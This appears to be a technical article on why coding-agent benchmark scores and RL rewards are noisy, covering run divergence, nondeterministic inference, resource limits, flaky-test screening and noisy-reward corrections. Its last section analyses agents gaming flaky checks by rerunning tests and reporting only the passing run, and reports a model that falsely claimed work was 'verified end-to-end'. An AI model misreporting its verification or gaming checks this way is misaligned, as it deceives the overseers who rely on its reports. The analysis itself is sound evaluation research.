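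Two runs of the same agent usually diverge within the first 1% of their text. For DeepSWE-preview with the simpler scaffold, the first difference typically came at the fifth token at the recommended temperature and at the 56th at temperature 0. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B had to change how Django splits long lists into pages. Both runs began with the same 93 tokens, then one proposed searching for the relevant class and the other proposed checking Django's source code. The first run looked in a single file and eventually inserted its new code where it caused a syntax error. The second searched a whole directory and solved the task.

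Bjarnason and colleagues think this small difference cascaded into opposite outcomes. That is plausible, but one pair of runs can't show that the wording caused the failure, because the runs could also have diverged at many later steps.

### Any of five and all of five

Two measures describe what happens when an agent gets several attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent has attempted each task m times and succeeded c times on a given task, the estimates are:

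- **pass@k** = the average over tasks of 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)
- **pass^k** = the average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(m, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose an agent solves a task in four of ten runs. There are 252 ways to choose five of those runs, and six of them contain no success, so the task's pass@5 score is 97.6%. Its pass^5 score is zero because no choice contains five successes.

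| Agent | One attempt | Any of five | All of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym scaffold | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent scaffold | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

In a typical set of five attempts, DeepSWE-preview failed every time on 47% of the tasks, succeeded every time on 15.5% and had mixed results on the remaining 37%. If it had had the same 34.4% chance of solving each task, it would have solved 88% of them at least once and 0.5% all five times. The real figures, 53% and 15.5%, are much closer together because it solved some tasks almost always and others almost never.

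The table also shows that a later failure reveals little about an earlier success. After DeepSWE-preview has solved a task once, the chance that four more attempts will all succeed is 45% (15.5% divided by 34.4%), so at least one of them fails more than half the time. For Devstral-2, the chance of four more successes is 77%.

Pass@5 is useful only to someone who can tell which of the five patches works. In a benchmark, the hidden tests identify the working patch, with the risk of lucky passes described earlier. Pass^5 is more relevant to someone who plans to leave an agent unattended.

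Neither measure can reveal a fault in the scoring that affects every attempt. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) describes such a fault in a set of 4,320 attempts on τ-bench, which tests agents that carry out users' requests by changing a database. The recorded success rate was 94.3%. To find the correct result, τ-bench's scoring function resets the database and applies the reference solution, but it doesn't restore the agent's changes. Chen's own software scored each attempt after the session had ended, so it read a database that already held the right answer.

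Chen then replayed each agent's recorded actions on a clean database, and the success rate fell to 65.5%. Individual agents lost between 24 and 34 points, which changed the top-ranked agent. The replay exposed a mistake that thousands more attempts would not have fixed, because they would only have made the estimate of the wrong number more precise.

### Why temperature 0 is not deterministic

Even at temperature 0, where a model makes no random choices, the same prompt often gives different text. This happens because computers round numbers after each step of a calculation, and the order of the steps affects the rounding.

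Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it works from left to right, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If one processor core holds the 100 while another adds the two small numbers to get 0.8, the total is 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real models keep more digits, but each token depends on a huge number of such sums.

Many people assumed that the order varied because a graphics processor (GPU) has many cores working at once and some happen to finish first. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) argues that this is wrong for the calculations that language models normally use to produce text. A typical GPU can repeat the same matrix multiplication a thousand times and get identical bits each time. The order changes for a different reason:

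1. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is.
2. The software chooses how to divide each sum among the GPU's cores partly by the size of the batch. A small batch may leave cores idle unless it splits each sum into more pieces.
3. A different division changes the rounding, which slightly changes the model's score for each possible next token.
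4. If two tokens are nearly tied, the change can reverse their order. The model then writes a different token, and everything after it follows from that token.

The same batch of requests would give the same output every time, but no user controls who else is using the server.

To see how much this matters, the company asked the model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then diverged at Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

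A short final answer is more stable than a long text. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing only the load on a server running the popular software SGLang changed the answers to 33 of 1,319 school maths problems, or 2.5%. But if each of an agent's 50 steps had a 2.5% chance of changing, about 72% of repeated attempts would take a different path at some point.

### The cost of identical output

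Thinking Machines Lab's remedy was to make each calculation "batch-invariant", so that it adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For matrix multiplication, the simplest way is to divide the work the same way for every batch, even when another way would be faster. For attention, the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones, the company fixed the size of each piece of work instead of the number of pieces. A text of 1,000 tokens always splits into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however many cores are free.

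With these changes, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the run took 26 seconds without the changes, 55 seconds with a first version of them and 42 seconds with a later version.

Others adopted the method quickly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) appeared the same month and reported an average slowdown of 34% for two of the three versions it tested. SGLang also accepts a seed with each request, which makes the output repeatable at temperatures above 0. The rival program vLLM has a similar mode, tested on dozens of models, but its manual, *Batch Invariance*, still labelled the mode a beta feature in November 2026. The Chinese company DeepSeek built batch-invariant calculations into its software, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the overhead as negligible for attention during text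 generation.

Much of the interest comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own output. One program usually generates the text and another updates the model, and small differences in their arithmetic can destabilise training. In Thinking Machines Lab's experiment, the reward collapsed partway through one run but not when both programs computed identical values. A standard statistical correction also prevented the collapse. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* reports that an early training run with fully matching arithmetic was 2.4 times slower than an ordinary one.

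On larger models, the slowdown in serving users can be far above 34%. Xin and colleagues tested two models, each spread over four GPUs, and found that SGLang's deterministic mode took 1.6 to 6.3 times as long per token as its ordinary mode, while vLLM's took 2.8 to 10.3 times as long. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that one user's request for deterministic output can force everyone else in the batch onto the slower calculations. In its test, the server's total output fell by 56%. The paper suggests this may be why people mostly used deterministic output for debugging and verification.

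Two papers from November 2026 report much lower overhead. Detent keeps the fast calculations that already give consistent results and fixes only the choices that depend on the batch. When tuned for the workload, it takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as the ordinary software. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the shape of the batch constant, which added 5.4% to 6.9% overhead in its tests on two smaller models. If these results hold up in everyday use, overhead will soon be a poor reason for an evaluator to do without repeatable output.

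Batch invariance removes only one source of variation. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) got identical results only when the GPU type, the software versions, the model's number format and the number of GPUs sharing the work stayed the same. Major library updates changed the model's internal values by 1% to 5%. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* deals with the number of GPUs, which batch-invariant calculations alone don't cover. Someone who uses a model through a company's service can't check any of these conditions or keep them constant.

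The output an agent reads from its tools also varies between runs. A test report often ends with the time the tests took, so even a deterministic model may receive a slightly different prompt on its second attempt. Repeating an attempt exactly would require both a deterministic model and a deterministic container like those described earlier.

Exact repetition lets a second party confirm that a particular model produced a particular transcript, and it helps a developer study a failure. It doesn't show how reliable the agent is, because 100 identical attempts contain no more information than one. To estimate a success rate, an evaluator has to sample repeatedly with different seeds.

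### Memory limits that change the test

The machine an agent works on can also raise or lower its score. When Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 on its own cluster, its scores didn't match the official leaderboard, and up to 6% of tasks failed because of container errors. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's cluster guaranteed that amount but killed any container that exceeded it, so a momentary spike in memory could end an attempt. The leaderboard's provider enforced the limit less strictly.

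In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* described an experiment that ran the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks under six settings, from this strict limit to no limit.

| Limit | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended amount | 5.8% | – |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | Within noise (p = 0.40) |
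| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Raising the limit to three times the recommended amount removed most of the errors but barely changed the score, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Anthropic concluded that in this range the benchmark becomes more stable without getting easier. That conclusion is slightly stronger than the data support, because scores in this range differed by just under two points, and some of that difference could be a real gain that the experiment was too small to confirm.

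Above three times the recommended amount, errors dropped by another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost four, so more than half of the gain must have come from something else, even if every avoided crash had become a success. Anthropic's explanation is that the extra memory let the agent use methods that had been impossible before. In one task that involves fitting a statistical model, some AI models begin by installing several large Python libraries. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any code. Other models write the mathematics themselves with Python's built-in tools and need far less memory.

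A tight limit therefore favors agents that use few resources, and a loose one favors agents that make good use of plentiful resources. Both are reasonable to measure, but scores from the two settings aren't comparable. Silva and colleagues found that ordinary tests also fail more often on constrained machines, but here the limit affects what the agent can write as well as whether that work passes.

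The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 SWE-bench problems ten times each, and scores were 1.54 points higher with five times the usual memory.

Repeating the benchmark on the same cluster doesn't average this effect out, because every run has the same limit. Bjarnason and colleagues' ten runs measure chance variation under one set of conditions, and differences between machines add to it. Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify two resource amounts for each task, one that the machine guarantees and a higher one at which it kills the container. The two should be close enough that scores at each differ only by noise. It also advises scepticism about leads of less than three points unless the set-ups match. Its staff have noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, perhaps because the model responds more slowly under heavy use, but they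 haven't measured this.

### Claims about numbers

Agents also make numerical claims, for example that a new training method lowers a model's error or that a rewritten program runs 3% faster. A rerun rarely gives exactly the same number, so the person checking has to decide beforehand what result would confirm the claim.

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. Training must continue until the model's loss on unseen text, a measure of how badly it predicts that text, is 3.28 or lower. According to the contest's project page, *Modded-NanoGPT*, the record fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 2.345 minutes in October 2025. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) reports a later submission of 81.2 seconds, an improvement of only 0.6 seconds.

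Because the loss varies from run to run, one run below 3.28 isn't enough. Entrants must submit enough runs to show, at p < 0.01, that the average meets the target. If the true average were above 3.28, results this good would occur less than 1% of the time. The number of runs needed depends on how far the entry's average is below 3.28. If the loss had a known standard deviation of 0.0015, an entry that averaged 3.278 would need four runs, and one that averaged 3.279 would need 13. With the same standard deviation, a method whose true average was 3.281 would get below the target in about a quarter of single runs.

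Something close to that last case happened when the organisers waived the statistical test for entries that only made the software faster, since these shouldn't affect what the model learns. A contestant later found that records 23 and 24 averaged 3.281, and records 22 and 25 very probably did too. The organiser, Keller Jordan, thought the likely cause was that he had altered some constants while re-timing record 21 with newer software, expecting a slight improvement. The waived test was the only check that would have caught the mistake early. Jordan let the four records stand because the fault was probably his and easy to reverse.

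The same records show how environment drift affects claims about speed. Record 21 originally took 2.933 minutes. Under new timing rules it took 2.997, and with a newer version of the software library PyTorch it took 3.014. Record 22 then took 2.990 minutes, which is slower than the time first published for record 21 but faster than record 21 under the same conditions. Record 25 was only another PyTorch upgrade, which saved about four seconds. To check an agent's claim of a 3% speed-up, one should therefore run the old and new programs several times each, on the same machine with the same software. Timings will still vary, which is a further problem when training pipelines use speed as a reward.

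A significance test also gives much less protection when someone tries many ideas and submits the best. If an agent tests 1,000 useless changes at p < 0.01, about ten will pass by chance. Agents can run experiments on that scale. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports about 10,000 training runs by the coding agents Codex and Claude Code, in a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of time. Claude reached a record of 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry. This version has a statistical threshold, meant to stop people from submitting a lucky random seed. The safest way to confirm a result from such a search is to run the chosen method again with seeds that were not used to choose it.

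Some disputed claims could be corrected from the existing logs, without new runs. Claude reported that, in one phase of the project, Codex had never repeated its results with different seeds. When a researcher objected, Claude found the repeats and explained that it had missed them because their file names followed another pattern. In another case, a Claude agent that monitored progress gave Codex's best result as 3,027 steps, although Codex had eight runs supporting a result of 2,949.

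Another contest, OpenAI's Parameter Golf, has a guide to *record submissions* that requires them to reduce loss by at least 0.005 nats, again with p < 0.01. The minimum keeps trivial improvements off the leaderboard, since even these become statistically significant with enough runs.

All these rules assume that the submitted numbers came from the submitted code. PaperBench, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, checks this. Agents must replicate the results of machine-learning papers from scratch and submit their code with a script that runs the experiments. The graders then copy each submission to a fresh machine and run the script there. They judge the results from this run, so an agent gains nothing by typing the paper's figures into a table.

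A single reproduction run doesn't measure how much the result depends on luck. If an agent tried 20 random seeds and wrote the best one into its script, a rerun on a fresh machine might well reproduce the result exactly, even though most other seeds would give a worse result.

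## How training pipelines screen out unstable tasks

In reinforcement learning, the verdict on an agent's patch becomes its reward. Training makes the agent more likely to repeat behaviour that led to a passing patch and less likely to repeat behaviour that led to a failing one. If a flaky test rejects a correct patch, the model learns to avoid something that worked. Nobody will probably notice, because a large training run grades far more patches than anyone can read. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a family of models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes training steps that each use about 25,000 attempts.

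Many pipelines use a method called GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of errors in automated grading, give the rule for how strongly each attempt counts:

weight = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose an agent solves a task correctly eight times. If the tests pass all eight patches, every reward is 1 and every weight is zero, so the model learns nothing from the group. If a flaky test rejects one of the patches, that patch gets a weight of −2.65 and each of the others gets +0.38. Training then strongly discourages the model from producing a patch that was as good as the rest.

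### Four rules for keeping a task

Developers try to prevent this by testing the tasks before training on them, mostly by running the reference patch several times. Four accounts from 2026 describe quite different rules:

- Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL*, which describes the company's work on public task collections, reports running each reference patch in a fresh sandbox and retrying failures up to ten times.
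- *MiMo-V2.6* requires the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests to give the expected results both before and after the reference patch, and to keep giving them over eight reruns.
- Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CodeMidas*, the source of some of MiMo-V2.6's tasks, use six fresh containers. Two hold the unsolved task and must fail, and four hold the reference solution and must pass.
- Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, run the reference patch three times with different random seeds and shuffled test orders, and require identical results.

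A rule that keeps a task if its reference patch passes at least once in ten runs hardly screens for flakiness. A patch that fails 30% of the time will fail all ten runs only about six times in a million (0.3^10), so the rule almost always keeps the task. A rule that requires eight passes in a row would keep the same task only 6% of the time (0.7^8).

| Rule for the reference patch | Survives if it fails 30% of runs | 5% of runs | 1% of runs |
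|---|---|---|---|
| Pass once in ten tries | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Pass all three | 34% | 86% | 97% |
| Pass all four | 24% | 81% | 96% |
| Pass all eight | 6% | 66% | 92% |

Prime Intellect's rule may have been stricter than the one in the first row. The company used the retries to separate flaky tasks from ones that always fail, and it lists flaky tests among its reasons for dropping tasks. But it describes the tasks it kept from one collection as those that "pass 10×-retry gold validation", which suggests a single pass was enough. For two other collections, it required two independent passes.

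The conditions of the reruns matter as well as their number. Li and colleagues shuffle the test order, which can expose order-dependent tests that eight runs in a fixed order would miss. Shuffling may also discard tasks that would have been stable in training, where the tests normally run in one order. Ye and colleagues run their checks with the same settings as training, which is sensible because a slower machine can make a test fail much more often.

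### What the screens removed

Li and colleagues' filter discarded 166 of 2,438 candidate tasks from SWE-Gym (6.8%) and 9.4% of the candidates from SWE-rebench, two public collections of Python tasks. Most of the 166 had tests that depended on the order of a set, randomised hash values or the machine's time zone. These rates are the clearest published figures for instability in training tasks, because the filter checks only whether results agree across runs. They are probably underestimates, since the filter's three runs miss most tests that rarely fail.

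Prime Intellect's counts cover more collections but mix several kinds of defect.

| Collection | Tasks before | Tasks kept | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 4,578 | 4,522 | 1.2% |
| SWE-Lego | 4,432 | 4,323 | 2.5% |
| Scale-SWE | 20,181 | 17,202 | 14.8% |
| Multi-SWE | 4,703 | 2,232 | 52.5% |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 32,079 | 6,275 | 80.4% |

Only the R2E-Gym figure is useful for measuring flakiness. Most of the 56 tasks dropped there came from the web libraries aiohttp and Tornado and had tests sensitive to timing or the network. The tasks dropped from SWE-rebench V2 include flaky ones, but also all the tasks in some programming languages, because the images for those languages were broken. The tasks dropped from Multi-SWE include some that the grader counted as solved before anyone had changed the code. Prime Intellect doesn't count flaky and broken tasks separately, so its much larger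 percentages can't be compared with Li and colleagues' 6.8% and 9.4%.

### Flaky tasks that look usefully difficult

Ye and colleagues tested whether screening improves the trained model. They trained one copy on 5,545 screened tasks and another on about 8,000 tasks from the same pipeline before cleaning and screening. The first copy scored 0.6 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro and 4.6 points higher on DeepSWE, another coding benchmark. Training on only 3,000 screened tasks also gave better results than training on the 8,000 unscreened ones.

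It is unknown how much of this gain came from removing unstable tasks, because the screening also removed leaked solutions, faulty tests and tasks of the wrong difficulty. Screening for difficulty alone can make a large difference. If a model always or never solves a task, every attempt gets the same reward, so the task provides no training signal for GRPO. When Du and colleagues built the training set for LEGO-RL, they kept only tasks that a model had solved one to three times in four attempts. Training on these tasks improved the model, while training on a random sample not screened for difficulty left its performance unchanged.

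Selecting for difficulty can increase the share of tasks with frequently flaky tests if an earlier stability check missed them. Suppose a task is so easy that every attempt is correct, but its tests fail at random 30% of the time. It has a 75% chance of passing one to three times in four attempts, and so of looking moderately difficult. Only about 14% of tasks in Du and colleagues' unscreened sample had mixed results, so the flaky task would be more than five times as likely as a typical one to enter the training set. Some pipelines, including MiMo-V2.6's, also discard groups of attempts with identical rewards during training, which favors flaky tasks in the same way.

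### Instability in other solutions

All four rules rerun the tests on the reference patch, so they can't detect instability that appears only with other solutions. They would not screen out the two SWE-bench Lite problems with unordered sets, no matter how many reruns they used.

Xiaomi's two pipelines partly close this gap. An agent attempts each task four times, and a second agent reads the patches, test output and logs to decide whether each patch is correct. If the second agent disagrees with the test result, the task may have a faulty test. This check can reveal correct patches that the tests rejected for whatever reason. But neither report describes grading the same agent-written patch more than once, so a patch that passes half the time might well pass its only run.

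Repeated grading would add fairly little time. In 3,699 of LEGO-RL's training attempts, which averaged 920 seconds each, the tests took an average of 36 seconds, or about 4% of the total. Running the tests five times on each sample patch instead of once would add roughly 16% to the time needed to produce and grade it.

An agent's patch may also make a web request that the reference patch did not. Li and colleagues record the web traffic from the reference run and replay it during training. If a request doesn't match the recording, their system reports an error and removes the task instead of failing the patch. This loses a task, but it avoids training the model to treat the patch as wrong.

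### Failures that start in the environment

Some faults produce stable verdicts that don't depend on the agent's work. Du and colleagues found that the grader itself applied the reference patch in about 2.5% of the tasks they inspected, so an agent could pass without fixing anything. Running the tests on the unsolved task would reveal this fault, but rerunning the reference patch would not. Prime Intellect includes a run on the unsolved task, as do Ye and colleagues. Du and colleagues also found graders that needed a network connection, and incomplete builds that could give an agent a reward of zero for a set-up failure. They now package what the graders need and make a broken build stop with an error.

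Other failures occur during training, after the tasks have passed every check. Du and colleagues give no weight to attempts that fail this way, which made up 2.4% of attempts with one agent program, 6.4% with another and 7.1% with a third. Although the sandboxes were the same, the main problem was timeouts with Claude Code and failed set-ups with OpenCode. Excluding timeouts protects the model from being punished for a slow machine, but it may also excuse an agent whose own commands hung.

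An outage can look like a model getting worse. In one of Du and colleagues' runs, the score on held-out tasks fell from 0.556 to 0.150. The logs showed that only 60 of 172 attempts had reached the tests, because task set-up had failed for the rest. Counting the missing attempts as zero would alone have lowered the score to about 0.19. In another run, all 1,024 attempts ended after a single turn because the software could not read the model's tool calls.

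Smaller losses can go unnoticed and still distort comparisons. Du and colleagues evaluated the same starting model four times and got scores up to 2.4 points apart. When they excluded the tasks that had failed to run, the scores differed by at most 0.8 points.

The scale of training makes some failures almost inevitable. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that runs sandboxes for the Chinese company DeepSeek. One unit of about 160 machines handles some three million sandboxes a day. At peak it holds about 380,000 on 30,000 processor cores, or nearly 13 per core. This usually works because an agent spends most of its time waiting for the model's next action. But if many test suites start together, each may get only a fraction of a core, and tests with tight deadlines may fail.

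Huang and colleagues warn that an agent can disrupt other work on the same machine by corrupting a file system or using up resources. Training jobs may also lose their processors to more urgent work during an attempt. DSec saves the sandbox's state so that the attempt can resume later and the interruption is not recorded as a failure.

### Rewards for speed

A reward for how fast a program runs is noisy on every task, whereas a pass-or-fail reward is stable on most. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tried to train models to write faster solutions to competitive programming problems, scoring each program by its rank among human-written solutions. When they reran unchanged programs on the machines that were also doing the training, a program's rank moved by an average of 41.2 percentage points.

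One reason was that the original tests took only 0.088 seconds on average, so a delay of a few hundredths of a second could change the ranking. Chambon and colleagues made three main changes to the measurement:

1. They generated larger tests that took longer to run.
2. They moved the timing to separate machines, where each program ran in isolation.
3. They corrected for gradual changes in those machines' speed, which raised the correlation between old and new rankings from 0.54 to 0.96.

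They also screened the 2,723 problems, keeping the 1,302 on which human solutions differed enough in speed to be distinguished from noise. With the ranking method they chose, a program's score varied by about three points across repeated measurements, while strong and weak solutions were 47 points apart.

Simply adding average running time to the reward had changed the share of programs that were both correct and among the fastest 30% by only 0.6 percentage points. With the full method, that share rose to 30.9% for a model with 32 billion parameters, compared with 13.7% after ordinary training for correctness. Better timing can't account for all of the gain, because the team also changed the reward formula and the training algorithm. But a reward based on the original measurements would often have favored whichever program happened to run when the machine was less busy.

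### How random errors shrink the signal

No screen removes every unstable task, so it matters how much harm the remaining errors do. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers*, describe a grader by two error rates. Call the false acceptance rate a and the false rejection rate b, and suppose that errors are otherwise random. A wrong patch then earns an average reward of a, and a correct one earns 1 − b. The difference between them is what the model learns from:

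J = (1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b

A perfect grader has a J of 1. In the earlier example, where a correct patch passes 95% of runs and a wrong one passes 2%, J is 0.93. The number of attempts needed to detect the difference grows roughly as 1/J², so this grader requires about 16% more attempts than a perfect one, and a grader with a J of 0.5 requires about four times as many as a perfect one. If J is zero, rewards carry no information about correctness, and if it is negative, wrong patches earn rewards more often than correct ones.

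Rad, Filom and colleagues, in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed when such errors only slow learning and when they reverse it. Their theory predicts that learning continues as long as J is positive. Their experiments on code generation broadly support this, according to Gupta and Joshi, but the errors also lowered the final scores. At a J of 0.3, models scored 14.6 when most errors were false acceptances and 16.0 when most were false rejections, compared with 20.8 without errors. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested whether more computing would close such a gap, using two small models and school maths problems. The gap persisted even with many more attempts per problem.

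Some results suggest that training can tolerate far more incorrect rewards. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which a model from the Qwen family reached 72% on a maths benchmark with the rewards for 40% of the questions reversed, compared with 76% with correct rewards. But a model from the Llama family collapsed when only 30% were reversed. Qwen is also a poor test case, since random rewards raised another Qwen model's score on the same benchmark by 21 points, possibly because it had seen the questions before.

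Evidence from coding agents is scarce, and the closest is an experiment by Li and colleagues. Their training method returns to an earlier point in an attempt, tries a different action and compares the two final verdicts, so it depends heavily on repeatable results. They randomly replaced the output of some replayed steps with output from other reruns. The trained model solved 36.2% of SWE-bench Verified without this noise, 35.6% with 5% of steps affected and 34.8% with 10%. The decline is plausible, but each figure comes from a single training run, and repeated runs of the full-length version of this training typically differed by 0.6 points.

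If the error rates are known, Cai and colleagues' "backward" correction can restore the right average reward. It replaces each reward with:

corrected reward = (reward − a) / (1 − a − b)

Suppose a wrong patch passes 10% of the time (a) and a correct patch fails 30% of the time (b). A pass then counts as 1.5 and a failure as about −0.17. The average for a correct patch is 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17, which is 1, and the average for a wrong patch is 0.

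The correction fixes the average but not the noise, because it also magnifies lucky and unlucky verdicts. It also requires good estimates of both rates. Repeated runs of the reference patch can provide an estimate of b for that patch, but measuring a requires patches known to be wrong. Cai and colleagues' other method requires only b, which it estimates by sending about a tenth of rejected answers to a second grader. Gupta and Joshi report that this method raised scores by 1.2 to 2.8 points with real graders.

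### Errors tied to particular solutions

Random errors do limited harm because they make some patches pass wrongly and similar ones fail wrongly, so their effects partly cancel out. This doesn't happen when an error always affects the same kind of solution.

Suppose there are two correct ways to fix a bug, and an agent uses each half the time. The first always passes the tests, but the second fails in 30% of runs because it sometimes finishes after a fixed wait has ended. The average false rejection rate is 15%, so the correction divides every reward by 0.85. The average reward is then 1.18 for the first method and 0.82 for the second. The agent still learns to prefer the first, and more training strengthens that preference.

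Tests that require a particular error message or function name can reject correct solutions, and these false rejections teach the model to guess the original developers' choices. Prime Intellect calls the rejections "pure noise", which understates the problem.

This distinction explains much of why two papers seem to disagree. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) studied randomly reversed rewards and found that moderate amounts did little harm to training. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) used wrong reference answers taken from the model's own mistakes, so the errors rewarded answers the model already tended to give. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy on five maths benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Cai and colleagues' second correction did not help, even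 when it used the true error rates.

Some wrong solutions can also be more likely than others to be falsely accepted. A wrong patch that passes half the time, like those with the unsorted sets, earns an average reward of 0.5. If none of the attempts in a group is correct, it will outscore wrong patches that never pass, and the model will learn to write more like it. Gupta and Joshi found that the worst outcomes, including complete collapse, occurred when a model could learn to trigger false acceptances.

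*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows mathematically that what a training program observes, including the rewards, is generally not enough to detect wrongly accepted answers. Separately checking whether some of the answers are correct can supply the missing information, and in the paper's experiments this reduced false acceptances and increased correct answers. For coding agents, regrading a sample of accepted patches several times would be one such check and would take little compute, though it would catch only the wrong patches that sometimes fail.

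## Whether agents could exploit unreliable checks

An agent with a wrong patch could exploit an unreliable check by rerunning a flaky test until it passes and reporting only that run, or by dismissing a real failure as flaky. Training could also teach a model to write patches that pass by luck, even if the model doesn't intend to exploit the check.

Studies have found that agents sometimes misreport their work and game tests, and often dismiss failures without checking them. But these studies did not isolate the effect of flakiness, so the claim that agents exploit randomness in a check is still supported mainly by argument.

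### Reporting only the run that passed

Suppose a wrong patch passes 10% of runs. If the runs are independent, it has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of passing at least once in ten tries. An agent that then writes "the tests pass" is reporting a run that did pass, but a reader will take the statement as stronger evidence than it is.

If a reader initially thinks a patch is as likely to be right as wrong, and knows that a correct patch passes 95% of runs, a pass on a single run raises the reader's estimate that the patch is correct to 90%. If the agent was willing to rerun the test up to ten times to get a pass, a pass raises that estimate only to 61%, because most wrong patches would also pass at least once in ten runs. A full record of nine failures and one pass would leave almost no doubt that the patch was wrong.

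Developers routinely rerun a test they suspect is flaky and accept a single pass, so an agent doing the same is not a sign of bad faith. It is a problem when the agent leaves the failures out of its report, but even that may be an oversight, since any short summary of a long session omits most of what happened.

The same selection can happen without an agent's involvement. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) points out that a pipeline which retries a check until it passes, without recording the attempts, accumulates accepted patches that passed by chance. Jarmak considers a retry legitimate if the record shows that only the environment changed, and not the patch or the check. That condition alone seems too weak, because a wrong patch can also pass by chance in a new environment, so the earlier failures have to count towards the verdict too.

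There is little direct evidence that agents rerun tests to get a pass by chance. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reran one Django test suite 22 times and a single test 18 times without changing its patch. It ran out of steps and failed the task. The paper treats this as wasted effort and notes that some reruns are reasonable, because an agent may need to see the error message again before choosing its next step.

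There is better evidence that agents claim checks they didn't make. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) summarises Anthropic's review of 886 internal sessions with a near-final version of its model Claude Mythos 5. In 16 cases, the model claimed to have finished or verified work when it had not. In one, it told a user that a workflow was "verified end-to-end" after running only static checks, and the workflow crashed as soon as the user tried it. Claude screened the sessions for problems, so the count is rough. An agent that never ran a test can't be exploiting its flakiness by reporting only a lucky pass, and its claim would be false even if every test were stable.

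### When a lucky pass pays more than a fix

Suppose an ordinary pass-or-fail reward gives an agent 1 for an accepted patch and 0 for either a rejected patch or admitting failure. Admitting failure then never has a higher expected reward than submitting a wrong patch. If the wrong patch has even a 2% chance of being accepted, submitting it has an expected reward of 0.02.

The agent could instead keep looking for a real fix. Call its chance of finding one s, and assume that the search costs no more than the gamble and earns nothing if it fails. Looking for the fix then pays more if:

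s > (chance that the check accepts the wrong patch) / (chance that it accepts a correct patch)

The table applies this to a correct patch that passes 95% of runs and to two wrong patches that pass 10% and 50%.

| Rule for acceptance | A fix pays more than the 10% patch if s is above | A fix pays more than the 50% patch if s is above |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 11% | 53% |
| Any of ten | 65% | 99.9% |
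| Two of three | 3% | 50% |
| All of five | almost 0% | 4% |

Suppose an agent has a 40% chance of fixing a bug, and a wrong patch passes the check 10% of the time. If the grader runs the check once, the agent does better to try to fix the bug. If the agent can retry the check ten times and hide the failures, it is more likely to pass by submitting the wrong patch. In practice a fix also takes more work than a rerun, so the agent needs a higher chance of success than these pass rates alone imply for a real fix to be worth attempting.

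An audit with a penalty changes the comparison. Suppose someone audits patches after acceptance, catches a share d of the wrong ones, and replaces the reward of 1 with a penalty of −L. A wrong patch that gets through the first check is then worth (1 − d) − dL on average, which is negative if:

L > (1 − d) / d

This condition doesn't depend on the patch's chance of passing the first check. The penalty has to be larger than the reward if the audit catches half of the wrong patches, and more than nine times the reward if it catches one in ten.

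Penalties also fall on honest agents. Suppose the audit is one more run of the same check, which catches 90% of the wrong patches that pass 10% of runs and wrongly catches 5% of correct ones. If the auditor reruns every accepted patch, a penalty of about 0.11 times the reward for a success makes an accepted wrong patch worth nothing on average. If the auditor reruns a random tenth of them, the penalty must be about ten times the reward. An accepted correct patch is worth about 0.94 times the reward on average either way, but in the second case one correct patch in 200 is penalized, and its author loses about ten times the reward.

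### Training on lucky passes

Training can reward a model for passing a flaky test by chance, even if the model hasn't identified the test as flaky. This could happen with the patches whose unordered sets sometimes came out in the right order.

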